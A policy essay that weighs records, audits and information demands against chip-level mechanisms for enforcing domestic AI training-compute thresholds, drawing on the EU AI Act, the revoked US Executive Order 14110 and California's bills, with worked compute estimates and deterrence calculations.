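# Does domestic regulation of AI compute need hardware mechanisms?

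## Compute thresholds and the two ways to enforce them

Since 2023, several governments have imposed legal duties on developers who train an AI model with more than a set amount of computation, known as a compute threshold. The developer must then take steps such as notifying an authority or assessing the model for severe risks. Each rule applies within one jurisdiction, and the regulator there needs a way to learn whether a company has crossed the threshold. It can use the ordinary tools of regulation, which are documents, questions, inspections and witnesses. It can also require computer chips to have features that measure or limit what they do. Much of the writing on these features concerns export controls and agreements between rival states. Far less of it addresses whether a country needs them to enforce a rule on its own territory.

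### What a threshold counts

Developers produce a model through training, in which computers process a very large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers step by step until its outputs improve. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that "compute" can mean either the machines or the amount of calculation they perform for a task. A threshold applies to the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is 10 trillion trillion of these steps.

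People often confuse this total with a speed. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's performance, in operations per second, to the car's speed. Even specialists make this mistake. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes the European threshold as operations per second. The American executive order of 2023 used both measures. It set a total of 10^26 operations for a model and a speed of 10^20 operations per second for large computing clusters, which also had to have fast internal networks to count. A cluster of exactly that speed, running without pause at its theoretical maximum, would need a million seconds (between eleven and twelve days) to perform 10^26 operations, and a little over one day to perform 10^25. Real clusters fall short of their maximum, so real runs take longer. To work out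 a model's compute from the size of the cluster that trained it, a regulator therefore also needs to know how long the run lasted and how close the chips came to their maximum speed.

Lawmakers chose this quantity because models trained with more compute tend to perform better, and better models may have dangerous abilities. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that the compute in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the past decade, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about a million times as much as the first GPT model of 2018. Pistillo and colleagues add administrative reasons. Training a model always requires compute, and the amount is a number rather than a judgement. Developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas tests of the finished model have to wait until training ends,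 and outsiders can in principle check it afterwards. A threshold also does not affect universities and small firms, because reaching it costs millions of dollars and usually requires specialised chips.

The measure is still crude. Pistillo and colleagues want lawmakers to treat a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and to provide a way to update it. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute, and some of these also let them avoid the threshold. For example, a firm could train a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never release it, and use its outputs to train a smaller model that stays below. Better enforcement would not fix this, because even a perfectly accurate count of operations is only as useful as the threshold it is compared with.

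### The thresholds lawmakers have set

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. It classes such models as posing systemic risk and imposes duties beyond those for all general-purpose models. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the threshold for reporting to the federal government at 10^26 operations. Pistillo and colleagues call it the first living example of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

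California's legislature had meanwhile passed a bill, SB 1047, with the same 10^26 figure. Its final version also required the compute to have cost more than $100 million, and it covered models made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, to further train a covered model. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. Although the order is no longer in force either, later state laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use the 10^26 figure too. The American threshold is ten times the European one. At the fourfold yearly growth that O'Gara and colleagues report, a tenfold difference is about twenty months of progress at the frontier, so the European rule reaches models well before the American ones do.

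In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Chester, surveyed the engineering behind compute policy. He finds that the European and American regimes, and the British one, which relies on voluntary testing, share a weakness because they all depend on figures that developers report about themselves. None had set up an independent technical way to confirm that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run.

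### Records, or features in the chip

Records-based enforcement checks a developer's compute use much as a tax authority checks a company's income. The developer files a report, and the regulator can demand the supporting documents, send auditors, and compare the developer's figures with third-party records, which cloud providers, chip sellers and electricity suppliers keep for their own purposes. Employees can come forward if the report is false. This requires no special hardware, and much of the material already exists, because a cloud provider that bills by the hour has to know which chips a customer rented, how many and for how long. The obvious weak points are deliberate concealment by people inside the firm (insider evasion) and run splitting, in which a developer divides one training run among several providers or accounts so that no part of it looks large. If a company trains in its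 own data centre, the regulator also has no cloud bills to check.

A hardware mechanism is a feature of a chip, or a device attached to it, that measures, proves or limits how someone uses the chip. Such features are familiar outside AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a think tank, cites Apple's iPhone, whose hardware prevents the owner from installing unauthorised applications, and Google's data centres, where hardware features let the company confirm remotely that nobody has compromised its chips. Researchers propose several mechanisms for AI chips. On-chip metering keeps a protected count of the operations a chip has performed. Remote attestation produces a signed statement of the chip's identity and software that an outsider can check. Location checks estimate where a chip is from how quickly it responds to a distant server. Licences are digital keys that run out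 after a set amount of work, so that the chip stops or slows unless the authority renews them. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose combining several of these functions in a separate processor, sealed with the AI chip in an enclosure that destroys its secret keys if someone breaks in. Some proposals are less drastic, and O'Gara and colleagues note that updating the software built into existing chips might be enough for some of them.

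A meter or a signed statement gives the regulator better evidence, but the developer can still break the law and face the consequences. A licence can stop the computation before any breach occurs. This gives an authority much more power, so an argument for meters does not automatically justify licences. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a policy paper co-written by the compute researcher Lennart Heim, argues that remote enforcement through chips has serious drawbacks and may be justified only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

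### Who holds which position

Ansari makes the clearest published case that a country can regulate AI compute with the tools it already has. He sorts twenty mechanisms by function and readiness, then assesses how well each would serve domestic regulation, agreements between two states, a treaty with a verification body, and self-regulation by industry. He concludes that domestic regulation can function with four tools: cloud providers' records, identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of compute, software that recognises AI training by its pattern of activity, and the provider's ability to cut a customer off. The least mature hardware matters most for treaties. He rates on-chip metering as usable with caveats for domestic regulation and as a strong fit for a treaty, and he sees little domestic use for off-switches built into chips.

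Ansari means that the tools are sufficient for the reporting and licensing regimes of the AI Act and the revoked executive order, which he himself faults for relying on self-reported figures. All four tools work through the cloud provider, so they miss a developer with its own data centre, as he acknowledges. The recognition software reached 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs in cooperative conditions, but nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who disguises the work. Elsewhere in the paper he rates identity checks as a near-term prospect, a step short of deployable. He based the ratings on his own reading of the literature, without a panel of experts. He also counts attestation from protected areas inside the chip, a hardware mechanism, among the strong fits for domestic regulation, though he judges that it still needs research before regulators could rely on it.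 His mechanisms do not include subpoenas or whistleblowers.

*Beyond Training* (2026), which covers inference (the running of finished models), describes a similar division of labour. It argues that a domestic regulator's advantage is direct enforcement, while a multilateral body's is verification. It also concedes that domestic tools bind cooperative companies within the country, but that a determined company can move its computing abroad.

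The designers of the hardware give some support to this view. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect the most distinctive advantages of their technology to be in international governance, although they use that term broadly enough to include steps one state takes alone. Petrie and colleagues think automatic enforcement is valuable where ordinary deterrence fails, such as with terrorists who do not care about punishment or powerful states that can resist it. An AI company with offices, staff and bank accounts in the country that regulates it usually does care about punishment and cannot resist it.

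Bernabei and colleagues thought in 2024 that checks built into chips might first arise at national level, because a government would want to know with confidence whether companies within its jurisdiction comply. This forecast depends on the technology proving feasible, and it does not imply that a national rule must fail without such checks. Much of their article covers obstacles, such as who would do the checking, how the regulator would protect what it learned, and how companies would react to a government monitor in their chips. They conclude that the main constraint is political, not technological, which looks optimistic beside Ansari's survey two years later. That survey lists on-chip metering among the mechanisms that still need research and cites the lack of working prototypes.

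O'Gara and colleagues present hardware as an aid to complying with existing rules. They write that signed measurements of compute would be valuable wherever a policy requires reports above a threshold, and they name the executive order and the AI Act. They expect the greatest benefit where trust is low, such as between commercial or geopolitical competitors, and they reserve licences for cases where the risk warrants them. Their stated aim is to give governments optional tools.

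The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, makes a more demanding argument. It claims that governments' ability to impose safety rules depends on whether they can assure everyone that no credible attempt to break the rules would succeed. Without that assurance, concern about who can release more powerful systems first continues to dominate. The memo discusses single governments as well as coalitions, so the argument applies to domestic regulation. Its strength depends on how much assurance competitors need. Records may be enough if each firm believes that an audit or a disaffected employee would probably expose a cheating rival, but they may not be if a single undetected run could bring a decisive lead.

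A search found no author who states outright the opposite claim, that legal powers alone suffice within one country. The argument for it would be roughly that a training run above the threshold needs many chips, a great deal of electricity and a sizeable staff, all of which leave traces. A domestic regulator can compel people to produce those traces and punish them for lying, so a meter on the chip would mostly confirm what the regulator could learn anyway. None of the works discussed above makes the flat claim that a domestic threshold is unenforceable without hardware, either. The positions people have defended are closer together and differ mainly over how much confidence a threshold rule requires and against what sort of developer.

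### What a decision-maker has to settle

The designer of a national regime must first decide what the regulator needs to be able to check. Finding a run that a developer never mentioned is much harder than confirming the total reported for a known run. The designer can then ask how much reports, information demands and audits can establish, and whether records held by cloud providers, chip sellers and electricity suppliers would expose a false figure. The designer must also judge whether employees would know if managers hid a run, and whether they would dare to speak. The agency may also lack staff who can read the records it has the power to demand.

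Any remaining gap is the domestic case for hardware. The designer needs to know what a meter, a signed statement or a licence would add inside one country, what it would cost, and how long it would take to matter while legacy chips (those already installed without the feature) stay in use. A government might also want the same hardware for export controls or a future treaty, which could spread the expense but also tie a domestic rule to foreign disputes. The government needs all this information to decide when records are enough and when hardware is worth its cost, depending on the developer and the level of expected harm.

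## Deciding what the regulator must be able to check

Suppose a law requires developers to notify an authority once a model's training passes 10^26 FLOP. To apply it, an inspector must establish who holds the chips, which training run used them, how many operations that run performed, which of those operations the law counts, and whether the developer then notified the authority. Records and hardware differ in how much evidence they can provide about each of these facts.

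| Fact | What records could show | What hardware could show |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the chips | Sales, leases and cloud accounts, checked by site visits | A chip's identity and perhaps its rough location, but not who controls the company using it |
| Which run they served | Job logs, project plans, engineers' accounts | With remote attestation, the software a chip had loaded; a bare count carries no label |
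| How many operations the run used | An estimate from chip-hours, or from the model's size and training data | A direct count, if nobody can alter the meter |
| What counts towards the total | Documents that explain the purpose of each job | Almost nothing |
| Whether the developer met its duties | Test results, risk assessments, incident reports | At most, that a specified test ran and gave a certain result |

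Cloud providers' billing records cover much of the upper half of this table, and Ansari lists network layout and power draw among the other data that providers already collect. Power readings alone are weaker evidence, because a climate simulation or a financial model can also produce a large, steady load. Ansari found no published study of how often such readings would raise a false alarm.

A meter on the chip would count operations more accurately, but it would not show which run they belong to. If a cluster trains a model for three months and then answers customers' questions for another three, the final count covers both. Dividing it requires logs from the software that assigned the jobs, which the developer runs. Attestation could connect a chip to a particular program, but Ansari points out that the versions then available for AI chips protected one chip at a time, while a frontier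 run uses thousands together.

The duties themselves are even harder for a chip to observe. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a model above the European threshold must evaluate it with adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Ansari describes proposals in which a protected area of a chip would certify that a certain safety evaluation ran and what result it gave. This would make it hard to invent a test score. A person with access to the developer's files and staff would still have to judge whether the test suited the danger and whether anyone fixed the fault it found.

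### Estimating the operations in a run

The European Commission (2025), in guidelines published that July, accepts any method of estimating training compute, provided that the result is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. It describes two methods in detail. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H each chip's theoretical peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that peak the chips achieved. The Commission gives the example of a model that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50 per cent, the total is 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

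The other method starts from the model's design. For many large language models it reduces to

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data, counted again each time the model goes through them. The six arises because each token costs roughly two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out the corrections. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. By the same formula a model with a trillion parameters would reach 10^26 after about 17 trillion tokens. The shortcut holds only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token.

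Having two methods helps an inspector because they draw on different documents. Chip-hours appear in data-centre logs and invoices, while parameters and tokens appear in research files. If the parameters and tokens imply 4 × 10^25 FLOP and the chip-hours imply 9 × 10^25, the developer needs to explain the difference. The cause may be innocent, such as abandoned experiments or low utilisation, so the mismatch helps the inspector decide where to look but proves nothing by itself.

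Utilisation is the weak point of the hardware method. Suppose an inspector has reliable invoices for 60 million H100-hours. At the 50 per cent utilisation in the Commission's example, the run used 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP and crossed the American threshold, but at 35 per cent, also plausible, it used about 7.5 × 10^25 and stayed below it. To tell which happened, the inspector would need the developer's performance logs or a count from the chips. The calculation also depends on the number format. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, and chips generally perform low-precision operations faster, so an inspector who assumes the wrong format will use the wrong peak speed.

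Because of the 30 per cent margin, a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may in good faith have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the European threshold. Any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 is compatible with a true total on either side of the threshold. This weakens the case for metering as a way to get exact totals, because a count accurate to 1 per cent adds little to a rule that tolerates errors of 30 per cent. Metering would still help against a developer who deliberately reports a tenth of the true total, but the invoices would also help with that.

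Providers must make their estimate before the main training run, because they have to reserve chips in advance and so know roughly how much compute they will use. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and the method behind it. If it doesn't, they must keep tracking the total during training. Planning documents are therefore evidence too. A developer that booked enough chips for 3 × 10^25 FLOP and reported nothing would have to explain what changed.

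### What counts, and the ways around it

Under the European Commission's reading of the AI Act, a model's compute total covers all compute that contributes to its capabilities, including compute used to generate private training data that the developer later discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. The total excludes compute used for failed data-generation experiments, exploratory research whose only product is what the staff learned, safety testing, and generating data that the developer makes public.

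These distinctions depend on the purpose and outcome of a job. A chip performs the same multiplications for a discarded sample, which counts, as for a discarded experiment, which does not. An inspector can tell them apart only by reading the project's documents and talking to the people who wrote them, and may still disagree with the developer in good faith. The rules are also not fully settled, because the Commission describes its guidelines as not legally binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

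Some techniques improve a model's abilities while keeping its compute total low. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four of them. The paper predates the guidelines, and the Commission has since closed some of the gaps in Europe.

Fine-tuning is further training of a model, usually on a small and carefully chosen set of data. It normally takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, and nobody proposes to regulate every instance. But a developer could train a model to just under the threshold, continue with a large amount of general data, and call the continuation fine-tuning. President Biden's order did not settle whether the extra compute counted. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting it once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original. They calculate from published results that this is roughly the point at which the model's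 error falls by a detectable 2 per cent. The Commission is stricter with a model's own provider, and adds everything the provider does to the model after the main training run starts to the same total. Other companies that modify the model generally take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the original compute.

Model expansion means adding untrained parameters to a trained model, so that the larger model starts with part of its learning done. Published experiments show compute savings of 20 to 76 per cent. The Commission requires a provider to include the compute that trained the original model, which prevents a developer from presenting two runs of 8 × 10^24 FLOP as two separate models. But because expansion saves compute, an expanded model can still match one that would have crossed the threshold while its own correctly counted total stays below it. Pistillo and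 Villalobos would halve the threshold for such models, or cut it to a fifth on the most cautious assumption.

The gap is wider for model reuse, in which a new model learns from an old one. In distillation, for example, a student model learns from its teacher's outputs. Kickstarting and reincarnation are related methods from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that these methods can cut the compute needed by up to about tenfold. The European Commission expressly excludes the compute that trained the teacher, so a student trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP stays below the European threshold however large its teacher was. Pistillo and Villalobos propose either applying the duties to any student whose teacher exceeded the threshold or lowering the threshold tenfold for models made in this way.

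An unreleased teacher model also poses an enforcement problem. Pistillo and Villalobos say that the success of the manoeuvre depends on whether authorities look for models that never reach the market. The Commission's answers to providers extend "placing on the market" to models used in internal processes essential for a product or service supplied to others, but a teacher used only to train another model does not clearly fit that description. If the law does cover such a model, inspectors have to find a training run with no product attached. If it does not, metering compute will not help, because the run breaks no rule.

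The last technique moves compute from training to inference, where a training threshold does not count it, for instance by having the model write many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than the efficient amount on each request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP needs around 10^11 FLOP per request when it runs efficiently. At 10^14 FLOP per request, it might perform like a model trained with 10^26. They think the much higher cost of each answer may limit the practice, although they saw OpenAI's o1, which relies on it, as a sign that it would grow.

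### How large a run at the threshold is

The physical size of a run largely determines how easily a developer can hide it. If an H100 performs 3.5 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 35 per cent of its peak, then 10^26 FLOP takes about 79 million chip-hours. To finish in 90 days, a developer needs about 37,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the run draws about 51 MW. A run of 10^25 FLOP over the same period needs a tenth as many chips and a tenth of the power.

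The same run needs fewer chips if they are newer. The table below assumes a chip that has 2.5 times the H100's useful speed and draws 2 kW on the same basis, which is roughly the change from the H100 to Nvidia's later Blackwell generation.

| | Chip-hours | Chips for a 90-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP on H100s | 79 million | 37,000 | 51 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP on newer chips | 32 million | 15,000 | 29 MW |
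| 10^25 FLOP on H100s | 7.9 million | 3,700 | 5 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP on newer chips | 3.2 million | 1,500 | 3 MW |

A secret site for the largest of these runs would need a substantial grid connection, a cooling plant and many suppliers. A 51 MW run uses about 1.2 million kWh a day, compared with the 3,600 kWh or so that Ansari cites for training BLOOM, an earlier language model. The smallest run in the table needs 1,500 chips and 3 MW, which would fit in a rented hall of a commercial data centre. A developer could spread the same work over a year and need only about 360 chips. A threshold fixed in FLOP therefore becomes easier to evade with each generation of chips, even if nobody invents a new way of hiding.

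The number of runs to check is also growing. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the European threshold in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

A large developer could hide a training run at a site the regulator already knows about. A company that openly operates 200,000 H100s has 432 million chip-hours available in 90 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 18 per cent of these, and one of 10^25 less than 2 per cent. Because the buildings, chips and electricity use are already known, the company would only have to mislabel the job. If 5 per cent of the hours in its logs had no clear purpose, two runs of 10^25 FLOP could be hidden among them. To rule this out, the regulator must be able to make the company account for the whole fleet's time,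 leaving fewer unexplained chip-hours than the run it wants to detect would need. Confirming the figure for a declared run requires only the records of that run. If a developer splits a run among several cloud providers, the regulator faces the same problem across several companies' records.

### When a penalty deters

No authority will find every false report, and it does not have to if developers expect cheating to cost more than it earns. In the simplest model, a penalty deters when

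q × F > G

where q is the probability that the authority detects the breach, F the penalty, and G what the developer gains by evading the rule. The detection rate that the authority needs is therefore G divided by F.

Suppose evasion is worth $50 million to a developer, perhaps because it avoids a delay before release. A penalty capped at $1 million would not deter it even if every cheat were caught, while a fine of $600 million would need a detection rate of just over 8 per cent. California has a fixed cap, and the European Union ties its ceiling to worldwide turnover. A government with the low cap would do better to amend the statute than to spend money on meters that raise detection from 50 to 99 per cent, since the expected penalty would rise only from $500,000 to $990,000, still far below the $50 million gain.

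The model leaves out several factors a designer should consider. If a developer that is caught also loses its gain, for example because the authority can order the AI model off the market, then even the $1 million penalty can deter, but only if the probability of detection is about 98 per cent. Managers may fear prosecution or disgrace more than a fine that shareholders pay. Deterrence also depends on how likely the developer thinks detection is, and an overconfident manager may put the probability at 2 per cent when it is really 20. An 8 per cent requirement therefore needs a margin. Still, 8 per cent is a modest target, and hardware that makes detection almost certain goes far beyond it.

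### Reports, licences, caps and pauses

This reasoning suits a duty to report. Filing the notice takes little effort, so most of the gain from hiding a run comes from escaping the duties that follow the notice. If the authority discovers an omission six months late, it can still demand the information and order the tests. The public will have been at greater risk in the meantime, but the authority can still get most of what the rule was meant to provide.

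A licence in the legal sense is a permission that the developer must obtain before starting a run. An unlicensed run is unlawful from its first hour, so the authority can intervene without waiting for total compute to reach any level. The authority must still learn of the run while it is under way, which in the example above gives it 90 days.

A cap forbids a run from going beyond a certain size, so the running total matters as well. The 37,000 H100s in the example pass 10^25 FLOP on the ninth day and 10^26 on the ninetieth. A regulator that relies on quarterly returns would learn of a breach of either cap after it had happened. Weekly figures from the developer or its cloud provider would solve this for an honest firm. For a dishonest one, the regulator would need live data from a source the firm does not control. A meter or limit in the chip is therefore much more clearly useful under a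 cap than under a reporting rule.

A pause is even harder to check, because the authority must establish that no large run is under way anywhere in its territory. With no declared run to start from, it must account for all the big clusters, most of which will still be serving customers. Software that recognises training would help for now, but Ansari warns that training and inference may become more alike.

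Developers gain more from cheating when the rule is stricter. A reporting duty may cost a developer tens of millions of dollars in delay, whereas a cap could deny it a model worth billions. If the forbidden model is worth $5 billion, a $600 million fine would not deter the developer even if detection were certain. If the chance of detection were one half, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion. Few legislatures would set such a fine and few companies could pay it, so a cap needs either other sanctions, such as an order to delete the model, or a means of stopping the training run.

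### When the harm comes before the penalty

Besides its argument about assurance among competitors, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) raises a more basic objection to relying on penalties. Fines come after a breach, and the memo argues that if the breach leads to a catastrophe, enforcement could by then be pointless. It proposes a chip that prevents the breach by limiting the FLOP in a training run, refusing large computations without an unexpired licence, or requiring standard safety tests as part of the training program.

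The objection is partly right. The threat of a penalty can prevent a catastrophe as well as a minor offence. But the threat weakens when the possible harm exceeds everything the offender owns. A company worth $100 billion that risks a trillion dollars of damage to other people can lose at most a tenth of that amount. The threat also fails if the company does not believe in the danger, or expects the new model to make it too rich or powerful to punish.

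The value of preventing hidden runs depends on how likely one is to cause a disaster, which nobody knows. Suppose a hidden run has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, for an expected harm of $1 billion. A mechanism that lowers the chance of such a run from 5 per cent to 1 per cent is then worth $40 million. If the chance of disaster is one in 100,000, the same mechanism is worth $400,000. People who disagree about whether domestic rules need hardware mechanisms often disagree, in effect, about this probability.

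The possibility that penalties will come too late is also a weaker argument for making chips enforce the rule than it seems. Much of the harm that lawmakers fear would come after training, when the developer releases the model, uses it internally or loses it to thieves. Training takes weeks or months, so an auditor or employee may expose the run before then, and a court can forbid the release. That opportunity ends when the weights (the trained parameters) become public, because nobody can recall the copies. A cloud provider can also cut off an unlicensed customer without any new hardware. The argument supports licences and built-in limits but not meters, which only supply evidence. It applies only to rules whose breach could quickly become irreversible, so it has little force when a developer notifies the regulator late.

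The calls in 2026 to slow AI development show where hardware mechanisms might have a larger role. The news agency ANI reported in September that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to accept evaluators. These steps are voluntary and include no compute limit for a chip to enforce. Evaluators could address the problem of timing without hardware mechanisms because they could see a training run in progress, but only if the company showed it to them.

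If a government turned pacing into a binding cap, a company that cheated while its rivals held back could gain a lead that no fine would take away. The regulator would have good reason to want a mechanism that stops the training run. It would still have to decide what counts toward the cap, because a limit on training compute, even if the chips enforced it strictly, would leave a developer free to distil an existing model or use more compute for inference.

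## Using reports, information demands and audits

Most compute rules so far are reporting requirements, and none of the laws described below limits the size of training runs. Regulators move from notice to information demands, audits and penalties. These steps depend on one another, because an agency can send a demand only to a company it knows about.

### The American reporting order

Executive Order 14110 based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prepare industry for war and other emergencies. Section 705 of the Act allows the president to demand information by regulation or subpoena, require companies to keep records, inspect their books and premises, and take sworn testimony. A company that wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, and an individual can go to prison for up to a year. The executive branch therefore had most of the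 powers it needed to inspect companies without a new statute.

The order (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. Developers of large models had to disclose their current and planned training, who owned and held the weights, how they protected the training and the weights, and the results of safety tests. The order set the threshold for these reports at 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone who acquired or held a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

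The duty to report clusters could have given the department a list of places to check, but the threshold was too high. It was 10^20 operations per second, which corresponds to about 101,000 H100s at the peak speed used in the European Commission's example, or about 50,000 counting the faster operations on 8-bit numbers. A run of 10^26 FLOP lasting 90 days needs only about 37,000 H100s, so a developer could have trained a reportable model on a cluster that nobody had to report. To catch that cluster, the threshold would have had to be about 3.7 × 10^19 or lower.

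On 26 January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. That September, it proposed making the reports quarterly (Federal Register, 2024). By 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, a company would have had to notify the department of any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to begin within six months. The department would then have sent questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one. After its last reportable activity, a company would have had to confirm for seven quarters that it had nothing new to report.

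These dates leave a gap. A company that decided on 16 April to start a 90-day run would finish it on 14 July, the day before its next notice was due, and its answers might not arrive until mid-August. Assembling 37,000 chips takes time, so contracts and bookings would probably show that the plan existed before April, but the department would still have to ask for them.

The proposal also applied its threshold to a single run. Its definition of training included fine-tuning, but two runs of 6 × 10^25 operations on the same model could each stay below the threshold unless the department treated them as one. The European rule adds up all the operations a provider performs on a model, which leaves less room to argue that runs should be counted separately.

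Reporting would have taken companies little time. Commerce estimated that all companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on it, and that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. If there were 15, each would have spent about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

The legal basis was weaker than the list of powers suggests. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum written while the order was in force, explains that Commerce had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries and had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. Requiring reports indefinitely in peacetime was a new use, and in 1992 President George H. W. Bush had objected even to ordinary peacetime surveys as an intrusion into business. The memorandum considers the public arguments against the order legally dubious, but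 concludes that full federal oversight of frontier AI would almost certainly need new legislation.

The Act also expires unless Congress renews it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), Congress had extended it only to 30 September 2026. A reporting system that is based on section 705 can therefore lapse for reasons unrelated to AI.

Executive Order 14148 revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). The quarterly rule was still only a proposal, according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). Ansari concludes from the episode that compute reporting is administratively feasible, but that nobody has tested its accuracy against a developer who wants to deceive. One survey of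 companies that knew the government was watching them does not establish how accurate such a developer's reports would be.

### What Washington has done since

The federal government had not replaced these duties by December 2026. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary federal review of frontier models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the order does not require companies to get licenses or submit models for clearance before release.

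In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have required twice-yearly audits of frontier laboratories, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

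The two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the bill as covering risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports for developers who train models above 10^26 operations. The bill would have barred states from adding their own duties in these areas. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would preserve state laws that are more protective.

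The bill had not become law by the start of December. On 2 December, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects divided government to keep the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The new majorities will be able to issue subpoenas before any statute is enacted. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, list AI companies and chips among the subjects that incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate. Committees can compel documents and testimony, but only courts and agencies can impose a penalty for breaking a compute rule.

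The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to produce documents and write special reports, and it polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Reuters (2026), in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, reported that an official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry on 30 September. Axios (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks. The FTC could pursue a developer that misled the public about its safety measures. But it has no compute threshold to enforce, so it could act on a hidden run only if the developer had also deceived someone or treated them unfairly.

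### The European Union's powers

The AI Act gives the European Commission permanent powers over general-purpose models, which have included fines since 2 August 2026. The Commission's first source of information is the provider's notice, due within two weeks. If a provider doesn't notify the Commission and the Commission learns of the model some other way, it can designate the model as posing systemic risk.

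Every provider covered by the duty must also keep technical documentation and hand it over on request. Under an annex to the Act, this documentation includes the compute used in training, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. An inspector can compare the three figures, but a provider that does not know its energy consumption may derive it from the compute. The two figures will then agree even if both are wrong, so the inspector should ask whether the energy figure was measured or calculated from the compute.

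The Commission can then demand further documents and information. Its request must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information it wants, the deadline, and the fines for a wrong or misleading answer. It began sending binding requests in late August 2026, within weeks of gaining the power to fine. With a request, the Commission can get an answer the provider can be punished for in place of a vague public statement, though the request is not an accusation.

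If the documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through the provider's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Testing a finished model helps show what it can do but reveals little about how many operations were used to train it. The training code and its settings are more useful for that because they contain the number of parameters and the planned amount of data. Officials can enter business premises unannounced in a competition case, but the articles on general-purpose models do not let them enter a data centre that way. The Commission therefore depends mostly on the provider for information about compute.

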